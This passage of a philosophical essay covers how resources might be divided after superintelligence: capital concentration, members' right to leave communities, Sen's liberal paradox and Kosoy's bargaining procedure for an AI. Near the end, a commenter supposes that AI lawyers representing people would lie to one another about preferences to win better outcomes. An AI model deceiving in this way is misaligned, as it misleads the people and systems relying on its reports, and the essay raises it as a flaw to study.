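Even an equal division might not last. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time, or to their heirs. Today, as owners accumulate capital, labour becomes scarcer relative to it. This raises wages and lowers the return on capital, because extra hammers are of little use without workers to hold them. If robots can replace the workers, that correction disappears, and the wealth of whoever saves the most and invests best keeps growing faster than everyone else's. If Ana and Ben start with equal shares, and hers grows at 10 per cent a year while his grows at 8 per cent, she will be about six times as rich after a century and nearly 10,000 times as rich after five. Patel expects the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated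 of today's AI investors to end up controlling all the galaxies.

Dividing natural resources equally would do little to prevent this at first. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and they expect that share to stay low for a long time before perhaps rising to 100 per cent as technology approaches its limits. A galaxy might therefore earn its owner almost nothing for generations and later be worth more than everything else they own. Poor owners would have a reason to sell before then. The world's assets were worth about $500 trillion in early 2026, or $25,000 for each of 20 billion galaxies. If many people sold at about that price, an equal division would gradually turn into one based on wealth.

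Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive global tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. They admit that this would slow growth and that owners could move capital to countries with lower taxes, or into space. Even if the tax capped inequality, the problem of newcomers might return. Families could have more children without leaving each child poorer, so groups with high birth rates might come to own most of the world.

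Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates the prediction that labour's share of income will fall to zero from the claim that only a global capital tax could then prevent extreme inequality. The distinction is useful because a society could accept the prediction but choose another remedy, such as banning people from selling their last galaxy. *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Trammell and Patel, criticises economic arguments about AI for often relying on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd.

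Other writers doubt that inequality on this scale would leave anyone badly off. Shulman points out that some governments already spend half of national income. If total wealth grew a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing at present rates, the average person would be hundreds of times richer than now. Alexander makes a similar point more playfully in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks oligarchs are unlikely to end up owning everything, and says that even if they did, the worst case is that a person gets a habitable moon in a galaxy owned by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth.

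That might satisfy Ana, but it would depend on a donor keeping a promise, whereas the criterion of universal benefit would guarantee her a share. Ben would be dissatisfied either way, since a moon could support only a tiny fraction of the lives he wants to create.

According to a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the human share would fall to roughly zero because AIs would recognise valuable new kinds of capital before humans did. A ban on selling galaxies to AIs might protect human owners for a while, but it would also prevent sales that benefited both sides, and someone would have to enforce it against the AIs.

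## Should individuals or communities hold the shares, and can people leave?

Suppose Chandra's religious community has ten members and one of them, Dina, stops believing. If she holds her own share, she can stay or take her resources elsewhere. If the community holds all 40 units, she has to persuade the other nine, obey rules she no longer accepts, or leave on whatever terms the background rules allow.

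### Counting people or counting communities

An equal division gives different results depending on whether communities or individuals hold the shares. Suppose Ana and Ben each live alone and Chandra's community has ten believers. Dividing the 120 units by community gives Ana and Ben 40 each, while Chandra's community has only 4 for each member. Dividing by person gives everyone 10, so the believers have 100 in total. Dividing by community also rewards groups that split up on paper. If the believers registered as two congregations before the division, each of the four holders would get 30 units, and the believers would have 60 in total.

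Individual shares protect Dina from the other nine, but they can isolate people. Those who can withdraw from every disagreement may end up alone without wanting to. Chandra wants a whole district to keep the day of rest, which is impossible if any neighbour may ignore it. Individual shares also leave some people under the rule of others, because children will live in them under parents who hold the title.

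A community share makes a common life possible, but its members must then combine their values, just as they would in a shared simulated universe. For example, they have to agree on whom to admit and what to teach, and Dina could lose every vote.

Giving each person a share and letting people pool them is an obvious compromise, but it would not suit everyone. The Hutterites, a Christian group in western Canada, live in farming colonies that own all their land and resources in common. If each member could withdraw a field at any time, the colony would no longer own its land in the same sense. Anne Phillips (2007), in *Multiculturalism without Culture*, quotes the political theorist Jacob Levy's remark that "everything about a culture is an exit barrier". Levy thought that a culture with no barriers to leaving would not be a culture at all. A scheme for dividing resources therefore can't remove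 every barrier, and its designers have to decide which ones to remove.

### The argument from exit

Many defenders of community rule argue that outsiders need not interfere as long as members can leave. A full version of the argument has four premises about the members:

- They know about other ways to live.
- They can afford to leave.
- They have somewhere to go.
- They are able to want to leave.

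According to the argument, if all four are true and people stay, they accept the community's rule. The political theorist Brian Barry similarly inferred that people who remain in an association they have the power to leave presumably expect to do better there than anywhere else.

Kukathas asks for much less, requiring only that members have somewhere else to go and that the community have no legal authority to hold them back. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) explains that Kukathas considers leaving the individual's only fundamental right, and that all other rights either derive from it or are granted by the community. Kukathas admits that communities might then leave children illiterate, force young people into marriages or punish members cruelly. His position is consistent, but it makes members' protection depend heavily on the right to leave.

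### Do members know about the alternatives?

The best-known legal case on this point is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (US Supreme Court, 1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers, whose communities live mainly by farming and avoid much modern technology, kept their children at home after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The state fined them, but the Court ruled that their religious freedom entitled them to an exemption. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because only one of the three children had testified about her own views. He thought the others should have a chance to speak, since the decision could limit their choices later in life.

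As Phillips points out, young Amish people finish school with no formal qualifications, so they are probably poorly prepared to live elsewhere. Yet some do leave, around 20 per cent according to the political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev. Barry complained that Spinner-Halev used this figure in two incompatible ways, treating it as high enough to dispel worries that Amish people cannot survive outside, but too low to raise concern that they are badly prepared to do so.

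The rate at which people leave a community doesn't show whether they are free to leave. Suppose two communities have a hundred people each. In the first, twenty want to leave and all of them do. In the second, sixty want to leave but only twenty manage it. Both lose 20 per cent, although forty people remain in the second against their wishes. A useful study would have to ask those who stayed, in private, whether they would leave if they could.

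Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, disagrees with the many liberals who conclude that schools should teach every child to question the way of life they were born into. She gives the example of girls in an Orthodox Jewish community whose leaders want to shield them from outside influences. If the girls attended a school that taught them to question their religion, the community might consider them unfit for marriage. Parents who feared this would turn to private schools or teach their daughters at home. Ben-Porath accepts that the girls have narrow opportunities, but she doesn't think this violates their rights. She would help adults instead. For example, Wisconsin could have granted the Amish their exemption and also set up a fund to educate people who had left school early and later struggled to find work.

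Her proposal would help Dina once she had decided to leave, but it would not help a member who never learned that the fund existed. Without requiring an education in independent thinking, a resource scheme could require that every child learn to read, including in a language that outsiders use, and learn that they may leave, what they would receive and whom to contact. The curriculum in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* includes a list of communities that ends with a reminder that people can found their own. Chandra's community might still resent lessons about leaving, but inspectors would not have to judge its religion to check whether children had received them.

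### Can they afford to leave?

Kukathas thinks the cost of leaving a community affects whether people decide to leave but not whether they are free to. He imagines that he is a chief executive and somebody offers him a billion dollars not to become a professor. Leaving his job would be extremely expensive, but it would be odd to call him unfree.

Phillips replies that the example works because the cost is money, whereas someone who thinks of herself above all as a loving daughter loses something quite different if her parents cast her out. Phillips also notes that British courts have stopped treating consent as all or nothing. In *Singh v. Singh* (1971), the judges refused to annul the marriage of a seventeen-year-old who had given in to her parents, because nobody had threatened her life, limb or liberty. In *Hirani v. Hirani* (1983), the Court of Appeal asked instead whether pressure of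 any kind had overborne the person's mind, and took account of a nineteen-year-old's financial dependence on her parents. These cases concern marriage, but Dina's silence would raise the same question of whether compliance under pressure amounts to agreement.

Barry sorted the costs of leaving by what a liberal state may do about them.

| Type of cost | Dina's case | What the state may do |
|---|---|---|
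| Intrinsic: part of losing membership | She can no longer take part in the community's worship | Nothing, because a religious body may decide who belongs to it |
| Associative: comes from other people's free choices | Her brother refuses to speak to her | Nothing, because nobody may force him to |
| External: goes beyond what the group may rightly impose | Her employer dismisses her for leaving the religion | Forbid the dismissal, or make the group compensate her |

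This is useful for deciding what the background rules should cover. But Phillips objects that Barry has changed the subject from whether people can leave to whether what they lose by leaving is fair. Dina might stay in the community because her brother would stop speaking to her if she left, even though he has every right to do so.

A Hutterite who leaves a colony gets no share of its property. When a colony forced out several brothers who had converted to another religion, they sued for part of its assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim. Spinner-Halev suggests that colonies set aside a fund to give each leaver a few thousand dollars. Kukathas accepts that leavers have some claim to the property but doesn't see how anyone could calculate their share. Ben-Porath thinks the public should pay, because the colony has lost a member while the wider society has gained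 one, and because it is the wider society that values freedom of movement so highly.

Letting people take property with them can change the community they leave. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), the economist Ran Abramitzky studied kibbutzim, Israeli communities that traditionally owned property in common and paid every member equally. The most productive members could earn more elsewhere, but would lose their share of the common property if they left. Many kibbutzim fell into financial trouble in the late 1980s, and those left with less wealth moved further from equal pay, which suggests that common property had helped hold the communities together. If members had been able to take their share with them, equal pay might have been harder to sustain from the start. This would matter less if machines did all the work, since no member would produce much more than another.

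### Is there anywhere to go?

Karl Marx observed that wage labourers can leave any particular employer but not employers as a class. Phillips uses this to argue that having somewhere to go is a matter of degree. Britain's Forced Marriage Unit, which was handling about 350 cases a year when she wrote, found safe accommodation for people whose families were pressing them to marry. This did not replace the lives they had left, and some became so lonely that they drifted back to their families, then contacted the unit a second or third time when the pressure resumed.

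Ben-Porath finds similar difficulties among the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some left by choice, and the leader sent others away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Many struggled with unemployment and drugs. One young man, Franky, left in his late teens after losing faith in the leader's teachings, and had no training or outside contacts. These are individual stories from news reports, so they can't show how common such problems are, but they illustrate what leavers may need. Ben-Porath proposes "entrance paths", meaning help from the receiving society such as job training, adult education, health care and support for organisations of former members. She also wants more laws like Utah's, which lets some runaway minors act as legal adults.

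Governments can make leaving harder as well as easier. Phillips describes women brought into Britain by husbands who were resident there. The women could not qualify for most public funds until they had lived in the country for at least two years, and they relied on their husbands to apply for their permanent residence. A woman who wanted to escape a violent marriage might therefore have no income and no right to stay. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that theorists have overlooked the state's part in making members of minority groups vulnerable, so they see only a choice between protecting the group and protecting its members, and miss options that would serve women and girls better.

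Ben-Porath assumes that a large, open society surrounds the closed communities, but a complete division of resources might leave no such society. If Ana wants no neighbours and Ben's city is full, Dina has nowhere to go, because the three original holders own all 120 units. The founders could prevent this by reserving some land, before the division, for a settlement that must accept anyone. Reserving 12 units would shrink each of the three shares from 40 to 36.

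### Are they able to want to leave?

In "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that the people who most need the right to leave are the least able to use it. Girls in many traditional communities receive less schooling than boys, are less likely to own property, and grow up believing that they should obey. Some may never see leaving as a real possibility. According to Ben-Porath, Okin still thought that any liberal defence of group rights must let an individual's right to leave override the group's rights.

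Fagan distinguishes three obstacles to leaving. A community may forbid something outright, threaten people with consequences such as banishment, or have shaped a member's identity so deeply that she would have to become a different person to leave. He thinks existing theories deal only with prohibitions and threats. His evidence for the identity obstacle comes from Sawitri Saharso's study of Hindustani wives in the Netherlands. They had the same legal right to divorce as other Dutch women, but many had learned that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that marriage makes her a mature woman. Their parents would often be too ashamed to take them back. Fagan gives no figures on how many stayed with violent husbands for these reasons.

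Kukathas would answer that people are free if they can act on their preferences, whatever produced those preferences. He also denies that a community's weakest members cannot leave. He notes that Amish elders seldom leave and that few people in refugee camps come from political elites. The powerful have less reason to go, so the poor and powerless may well make up most of those who leave. But even if they do, many others who are just as poor may be unable to leave.

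Phillips partly agrees with Okin but doubts that most people in forced marriages fail to notice the coercion. They generally know they don't want the spouse, but the prospect of losing their family holds them back. Phillips also draws on the legal scholar Martha Mahoney, who wrote about women with violent partners. If leaving is the test of whether someone can act for herself, a woman who stays must either have consented to the violence or be a helpless victim. Many of these women were neither. They endured the violence while caring for their children, and some hoped their partner would change, as a significant number of men did.

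Dina may likewise stay for her children without accepting the community's rules. The background rules could let her live outside for a period, with a right to return, so that she could find out what leaving was like before deciding for good. But they could not ensure that every member would want to try, especially in a community whose founder had designed its members to be content.

### Leaving or arguing

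The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit from voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied customer can buy from another firm (exit) or complain and try to improve the first one (voice). Hirschman worried that enthusiasm for exit would discourage people from complaining.

Suppose four of the ten believers want a less strict day of rest. If they stay and persuade two others, they will have a majority, but if they leave, the remaining six will be unanimous. Their departure would make the community stricter, and children born there later would hear from fewer dissenters.

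The legal theorist Ayelet Shachar, whose work Phillips discusses, wants to let people leave part of a group's authority without leaving the group. The community might control marriage and divorce, for example, but Dina could take her divorce to an outside court if she thought the community was treating her unfairly, and still remain a member. Shachar expects communities to reform their harsher rules to keep members from taking their cases elsewhere. Oonagh Reitman doubts this because she thinks some Orthodox Jewish leaders care more about following what they regard as God's commands than about keeping up their numbers, so they would willingly carry on with fewer but more committed followers.

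Courts can also weaken members' voice by deciding who speaks for a group. The Boy Scouts of America expelled James Dale, an assistant scoutmaster, after learning that he was gay. The US Supreme Court upheld the expulsion, reasoning that opposition to homosexuality was part of the association's message. The legal scholar Madhavi Sunder objected that the members disagreed about homosexuality and that the Court had treated the leaders' view as everyone's. A resource scheme would have the same problem if it let "the community" hold a share without saying how the members make decisions.

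### Do people choose governments by moving?

If dissatisfied people move, rulers have a reason to treat them better. The economist James Buchanan (1996) argued that governments in a federation compete with each other, and that the prospect of people leaving limits their power over individuals. In 1956, the economist Charles Tiebout proposed that people sort themselves among local governments by choosing the mix of taxes and services that suits them. His model assumes that people know all the options, have many towns to choose from, can move freely, and live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place.

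Tests of Tiebout's idea have given mixed results. *Do People Vote with Their Feet?* (Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh, 2008) found that as air quality changed across Californian neighbourhoods in the 1990s, people moved towards cleaner air, as Tiebout would have predicted. *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting* (Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf, 2003) covered the period from 1850 to 1990, when moving became much cheaper. If people mainly chose places for their public services, American towns and counties should have grown more different from one another over that period, but they grew more alike on the measures the paper used. The two findings are compatible, since people may care about local conditions and still choose where to live mostly for other reasons.

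In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Alexander observes that Americans can easily move among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few do so for political reasons. He thinks property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. Large shares and capable machines might remove the need for a job and pay for any move, which would bring people closer to Tiebout's assumptions, but they would not give Dina new friends. However rich people are, the threat that they will leave may therefore do little to restrain a community whose members love one another.

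### What Dina could take from 40 units

A guaranteed right to leave should include some resources that Dina can take with her. The table compares four possible rules. In one, the community sets aside 10 units for a temple and a school, and only the other 30 count toward what she can take.

| Rule | Dina receives | Average for the nine who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers take nothing | 0 units | 4.44 units |
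| A tenth of everything | 4 units | 4 units |
| A tenth of the land outside the temple and school | 3 units | 4.11 units |
| A generous fixed payment | 8 units | 3.56 units |

If leavers take nothing, the other nine gain land whenever someone goes, so they have a reason to drive Dina out. If each leaver takes 8 units, five leavers would take all the land, and even contented members might hurry to leave before the others did. If Dina takes a tenth of everything, the average holding stays at 4 units, so by that measure nobody gains or loses when she leaves.

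The temple and school complicate this result, because nine people need nearly as much space for them as ten. At first, each member has 3 of the remaining 30 units to farm. If five people leave with 4 units each, the community has 20 left, of which 10 are farmland, or 2 for each remaining member. If the leavers receive 3 units each, the five who stay still have 3 each to farm. In effect, each leaver gives up one unit for buildings they will no longer use. Dina may consider this unfair if she never wanted a temple, but it lets the others keep the life they chose.

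Children make the portions smaller. If the ten believers have ten children and everyone has an equal claim, a leaver receives 2 units instead of 4, and Dina loses land because other people chose to have children. If each couple's children inherit only their parents' claims, someone with many siblings may leave with almost nothing. A guaranteed minimum of 2 units would prevent this only while the community had no more than twenty members. Beyond that, the community would need more land, fewer births or outside help.

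Dina's portion also has to be useful to her. If it is next to the temple and she opens a nightclub there, the believers lose their peaceful district. She might instead trade it for 4 of Ben's units, or receive part of the community's energy or computing power, which is easier to move than land. If the community settled far enough away in space, it could never send a message back to Earth, so Dina couldn't call for help or go home. The place that must accept her, and whoever enforces her rights, would have to be in the same region from the beginning.

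The community may ask its members to give up their shares permanently, since it won't want to build a temple on land that a member can withdraw. The philosopher Michael Otsuka has argued that adults can freely bind themselves to a community for life. *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004), a blog post on his book of that name, replies that the law already limits what people can promise away, for example by letting them escape hopeless debts through bankruptcy and badly chosen marriages through divorce. The background rules could similarly let Dina commit her land for ten years but not for life.

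An outside enforcer would have to keep a record of each member's claim and speak to members in private, because Dina might not dare to ask for her land in front of the other nine. It would also have to judge when to act without a request, because some victims will be too frightened or too young to ask for help. But an enforcer that acts on suspicion can make serious mistakes and may take people from homes they want to keep. In 2008, after allegations of abuse and under-age marriage, Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from a ranch belonging to the sect that Franky had left. Ben-Porath notes that some of the women did not want to go. Within two months, the Texas courts had ordered the state to return the children.

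## What if people care about what happens inside other people's shares?

Ana may hate what Ben does on his land even if she never sees, hears or smells it. This is a nosy preference, one about what other people do within their own shares, even when it has no physical effect on oneself. Nosy preferences violate the separability condition, so letting each holder decide alone can leave everyone worse off than they need to be. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that when people have such preferences, even a little personal liberty can conflict with what everyone prefers.

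### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considers rules that turn everyone's rankings into a collective preference. The rule need not put all the options in order, but it must always leave at least one option that no other option beats. Sen sets three conditions:

- **Unrestricted preferences.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
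- **The Pareto condition.** If everybody prefers *x* to *y*, the rule ranks *x* above *y*.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options. Whichever of the two options the person prefers, the rule ranks it above the other.

No rule meets all three conditions. Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt a lewd reader. The lewd reader would enjoy reading the book, but would get even more enjoyment from the thought of the prude having to read it.

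| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude is decisive over whether he or nobody reads the book, and he prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "the prude". The lewd reader is decisive over whether he or nobody reads it, and he prefers to read it himself, so "the lewd reader" ranks above "nobody". But both would rather the prude read it than the lewd reader, so the Pareto condition ranks "the prude" above "the lewd reader". Every option ranks below another, so the rule cannot select any of them.

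In this example the two people's pairs have one option in common. The theorem also holds if one person is decisive over *x* and *y* and the other over two different options, *z* and *w*. Suppose the first person's ranking is *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* and the second's is *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*, and that everyone else also prefers *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*. The rule must then rank *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, *z* above *w* and *w* above *x*, which is another circle. If both people are decisive over the same pair, a contradiction arises whenever they disagree about it.

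Two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, denied that Sen's condition described liberalism correctly, though they did not question the proof. Sen replied that he had been afraid of disputes about definitions. Other theorists hoped that the conflict would ease if the theorem allowed for people who describe the same events differently. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can arise even then.

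### The same conflict between two shares

Suppose Ana holds naked rites in her forest and Ben runs casinos in his city. Each gains 1 from their own practice and loses 2 from the other's.

| | Ben runs casinos | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana holds rites** | Ana −1, Ben −1 | Ana 1, Ben −2 |
| **Ana does not** | Ana −2, Ben 1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana is better off by 1 if she holds her rites, and the same is true of Ben and his casinos. So when each controls their own land, both end up at −1, although both would get 0 if they both held back. This is also an example of Sen's circle, because Ana's control of her land puts "both" above "only Ben", Ben's control of his puts "only Ben" above "neither", and they each prefer "neither" to "both".

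Nosy preferences do not always cause this problem. If each lost only 0.5 from the other's practice, both would end up at 0.5 and neither would want mutual restraint. But small dislikes can add up when there are many holders. If *n* holders each gain 1 from their own practice and lose *h* from every other holder's, each ends up with

1 − (*n* − 1)*h*.

With 8 billion holders, this is negative once *h* exceeds about one eight-billionth. It is doubtful that anyone's distaste adds up this way. Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed private utopias as a minimum standard, thinks most people care little about what happens far away, though they may pretend to care more.

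### Rights that come before the ranking

Nozick answered Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argued that rights fix some features of the world rather than rank outcomes, and that any collective choice is then among the possibilities that remain. Once the lewd reader has exercised his right to read the book, nobody needs to rank the possibilities in which he doesn't. This fits Nozick's general view that people have rights before any institution or social contract exists, and that these rights limit what institutions may do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*).

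The economist Kotaro Suzumura credits Nozick's passage with inspiring accounts of rights based on game theory, in which a right is the freedom to choose an action. A case like one of Gibbard's shows the advantage of this definition. Ana and Ben each raise a white or a blue flag. Ana wants the flags to match and Ben wants them to differ. If each must be decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own flag, the ranking is circular even without the Pareto condition, because whatever the outcome, one of them wants to switch flags. But both can have the right to raise whichever flag they like.

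This removes the contradiction, but Ana and Ben are both still at −1, and there is another outcome they would both prefer. Nozick also assumes that people have the rights in question, which is an easier assumption to make about reading a book than about controlling a galaxy that nobody owns yet.

### Rights that people waive

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1974), in *A Pareto-consistent libertarian claim*, proposed that a person waives the right to have *x* instead of *y* if other people's rights, or a preference that everybody shares, would then lead from *x* to something the person likes no better than *y*. For example, the prude has a right to have nobody read the book rather than read it himself. But if he used that right, the lewd reader would use his own right to read the book, which the prude likes less than reading it himself. The prude therefore waives his right and reads the book.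 Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's version of liberty as consistent with the conditions that Sen's version contradicts.

The rule works well for Ana and Ben. Ana would like to hold her rites while Ben keeps his casinos closed, which would give her 1 instead of 0. But if she insisted on holding them, Ben would open his casinos and she would fall to −1, so she waives her right. Ben waives his for the same reason, and the rule can choose mutual restraint.

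But an authority infers the waivers from their preferences, without either of them agreeing. In Sen's example, it gives the book to the person who didn't want it instead of the person who did. People may also misstate their preferences. Suppose Ben dislikes casinos and would never run one. Ana then has no reason to waive anything, so she holds her rites and Ben gets −2. If he convinces the authority that casinos are worth 1 to him, it will infer waivers from both of them and he will get 0.

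### Contracts between holders

Ana and Ben could instead sign an actual contract in which each promises to abstain. This respects their control over their shares and makes both better off, so it seems a defender of division should recommend it.

The contract is harder to enforce than to sign. Each party would gain 1 by secretly breaking it, so somebody must be able to look inside both shares. Such inspection is impossible if the shares are as isolated as the Dominions described earlier, and unwelcome even if possible. Sen made a similar objection about the book. If the prude promised to read it, somebody would have to check that he was reading and not just turning the pages.

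Contracts also become harder to arrange as the number of holders grows. Suppose each of a thousand holders gains 1 from their own practice and loses 0.002 from every other holder's. If nobody abstains, each ends up with 1 − 999 × 0.002, or about −1. All of them would be better off if everyone abstained, but a holder who refuses to sign keeps the gain of 1 and still benefits from the others' restraint. If everyone reasons this way, nobody signs. Forcing holdouts to join would solve the problem, but then some people would be deciding what others may do in their own shares.

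### Is an objection to cruelty nosy?

A planner could also ignore nosy preferences. A critic of Sen argues on Econlib that a true liberal should not be nosy, but recognises that nosiness is not unusual in a free society. Ana's rites and Ben's casinos would then each count as a gain of 1, and the planner would approve both. This ends the circle by overruling Ana and Ben's shared wish to have neither practice.

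The case is more troubling if Ben replaces the casinos with dog fights. As before, Ana lives elsewhere and the fights do not affect her physically, but she wants them to stop. It would be strange to dismiss her objection as nosiness. But giving in to such objections can look just as bad. In Kosoy's example, a majority of people might be disgusted by gay sex and prefer that it not happen anywhere. Kosoy would rather accept distant things that seem wrong than let other people control one's own life.

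The cases differ in whether anyone besides the objector has a complaint. Gamblers and gay couples have agreed to what they do, but the dogs are hurt and cannot leave. A planner could therefore give no weight to Ana's distress in any of these cases and still ban dog fights for the dogs' sake. Her objection would matter as evidence that Ben is harming someone, and its force would not depend on how many people shared it or how upset they were.

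This seems the best way to treat moral objections, but it requires a view about who can be a victim, and people disagree about fish, embryos and simulated characters. If Chandra believes that gambling damages the gambler's soul, she will say that she is speaking for a victim too. Anyone who proposes to disregard nosy preferences must first settle these moral questions, which division was supposed to leave to each holder.

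### Kosoy's two bargains

Kosoy has proposed a procedure that ignores nosy preferences at first and includes them later. It uses cooperative bargaining, in which a formula selects an outcome based on everyone's utilities and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. The participants are the people alive when the AI starts running.

Let *x*ᵢ be everything that person *i* experiences over a lifetime, *x*₋ᵢ everything that the other participants experience, and *y* everything else that people care about but that none of the participants can observe directly. Kosoy's "denosing" operator *D*ᵢ turns the person's utility function *u*ᵢ into

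(*D*ᵢ*u*ᵢ)(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = max *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*),

where the maximum is over every possible set *x*′ of experiences for the other participants. In effect, each person imagines that everybody else is living exactly as that person would like, whatever they are really doing. The procedure has three steps:

1. The AI finds a bargain using the denosed utilities. The disagreement point is that everyone dies, which Kosoy expects if nobody builds an AI with acceptable goals.
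2. It works out how good this bargain would be for each person by their original utility function. The results become the new disagreement point.
3. It finds a second bargain, using the original utilities and the new disagreement point.

In the example, let *a* be 1 if Ana holds her rites and 0 if she does not, and let *b* do the same for Ben's casinos. Ana's utility is *a* − 2*b*, and Ben's is *b* − 2*a*. Ana's denosed utility is *a*, because she imagines that *b* is 0, and Ben's is likewise *b*. Both therefore go ahead in the first bargain, which gives each of them an original utility of −1. In the second bargain they agree that neither will go ahead, which raises each one's utility to 0.

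The order of the steps protects people whose way of life others dislike. Suppose a thousand holders each lose 0.01 from Ben's casinos, which are worth 1 to him. A planner who adds up utilities would close the casinos, since the total loss is 10. Under Kosoy's procedure, the second bargain starts with the casinos open, and the thousand can get Ben to close them only by offering him something he likes at least as much.

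The operator leaves some concerns about other people's shares in place. A dog's suffering is not part of any participant's experience, so it belongs to *y*, and Ana's objection to dog fights still counts in the first bargain. But if Ben mistreated Chandra, Ana's concern for Chandra would not count, and the first bargain would protect Chandra only through her own preferences.

Kosoy also suggested an "amplified" operator for people with extreme preferences, which also takes the maximum over *y*. A commenter asked who it should apply to. It can't apply to everyone, because then nobody's preferences would determine *y*. Applying it to anyone who would rather let bargaining fail and everyone die might silence altruists worried about enormous amounts of suffering. Kosoy was willing to accept that for people who would truly prefer universal death, but doubted that there are many.

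### A person whom millions want to harm

Suppose millions of people hate Felix and would enjoy his misery. Kosoy first considered a single bargain that uses everyone's original utilities. How Felix fares then depends on the bargaining formula. The Nash formula maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky formula gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could get without leaving anyone below the disagreement point.

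Let *t* measure how well Felix is treated, from 0 if his life is no better than death to 1 if he has his own private utopia. Each of *n* people who hate him gains 1 from their own utopia and up to 0.01 more from his misery. The Nash formula then maximises

*t* × [1 + 0.01(1 − *t*)]ⁿ.

| Number of people who want to harm Felix | Felix's *t* under Nash | Felix's *t* under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
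| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

Under Nash, a hundred mild enemies make no difference to Felix, but a million leave him barely better off than dead. The number of mild enemies doesn't matter under Kalai–Smorodinsky, but the intensity of their preferences still does. A single enemy who would gain 100 from Felix's misery and only 1 from a private utopia could push *t* down to about 0.5 under either formula. Kosoy warned that large differences between people's possible gains might disrupt Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, and that the procedure might have to exclude a few participants with truly insane preferences.

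The two-step procedure makes this less necessary. In the first bargain, each enemy imagines that Felix is already suffering, so nobody gains by making him suffer. If he gets a private utopia in that bargain, the second cannot give him an outcome he considers worse, whichever formula the AI uses.

All this assumes that the AI knows people's real utility functions. Kosoy suggested giving everyone an AI lawyer to represent them, so that nobody would have a reason to lie to their own lawyer. Someone pointed out in reply that the lawyers would have a reason to lie to one another. A lawyer could describe a tolerable outcome as worse than death to rule it out and get a better one for the client. If enough lawyers did this, no outcome would be acceptable to everybody, so the bargaining might fail and everyone might die. Kosoy agreed that the solution was unsatisfactory and mentioned possibly adding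 lie detectors and evidence from before people had a reason to lie.

### Copies inside someone else's experience

Another commenter found a problem in how the formula separates one person's experiences from another's. Suppose Bob wants to experience Steve's suffering in every detail. Bob's experiences would then contain a working copy of Steve. If the AI lets Bob choose his own experiences freely, the first bargain includes the suffering copy, and Steve can prevent this only by persuading Bob to give up the copy in the second bargain. If the AI instead lets Steve decide what happens to the copy, Bob may get the opposite of what he wanted. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to experience Hitler's suffering would instead experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

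A ban on copies may not be enough, because minds could also merge, or one person could gradually turn into another. Kosoy hoped that a more rigorous theory could prevent a person's preferences from applying to other people's minds, so that the AI could satisfy Bob's wish with almost any experience. The commenter replied that Bob might ask for strong evidence that the sufferer was really Steve. Kosoy admitted that the theory had bigger problems, so this objection remains open.

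### Moral trade

People may also want changes in other people's shares because they think those changes would make the world better. Toby Ord's 2015 article *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. For example, somebody who cares most about animals might give money to fight poverty if somebody who cares most about poverty gives up meat. Each gives up something they consider less important than what they get in return, and both believe the world has improved.

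Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, expects such trades to become much easier after superintelligence. AIs could search for deals on behalf of every group and make contracts that nobody can break. For instance, if most people did not care about the welfare of digital minds, a minority who did could pay the majority to treat those minds well, as long as doing so cost little.

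The largest gains may come from using the same resources to serve two sets of values. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. If the groups split their resources equally and use their shares separately, each achieves half of what it could have achieved with all the resources. If they instead create one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, each might achieve nearly all of it.

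Forethought is less hopeful about groups that each want as much as possible of a different, very specific thing, such as a particular kind of experience. The most efficient way to produce what one group wants probably produces hardly any of what the other wants, so each may do best by keeping its own resources. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two groups devoted to different gods both want resources for worship, but no act of worship satisfies both, so either group could more easily make a deal with environmentalists.

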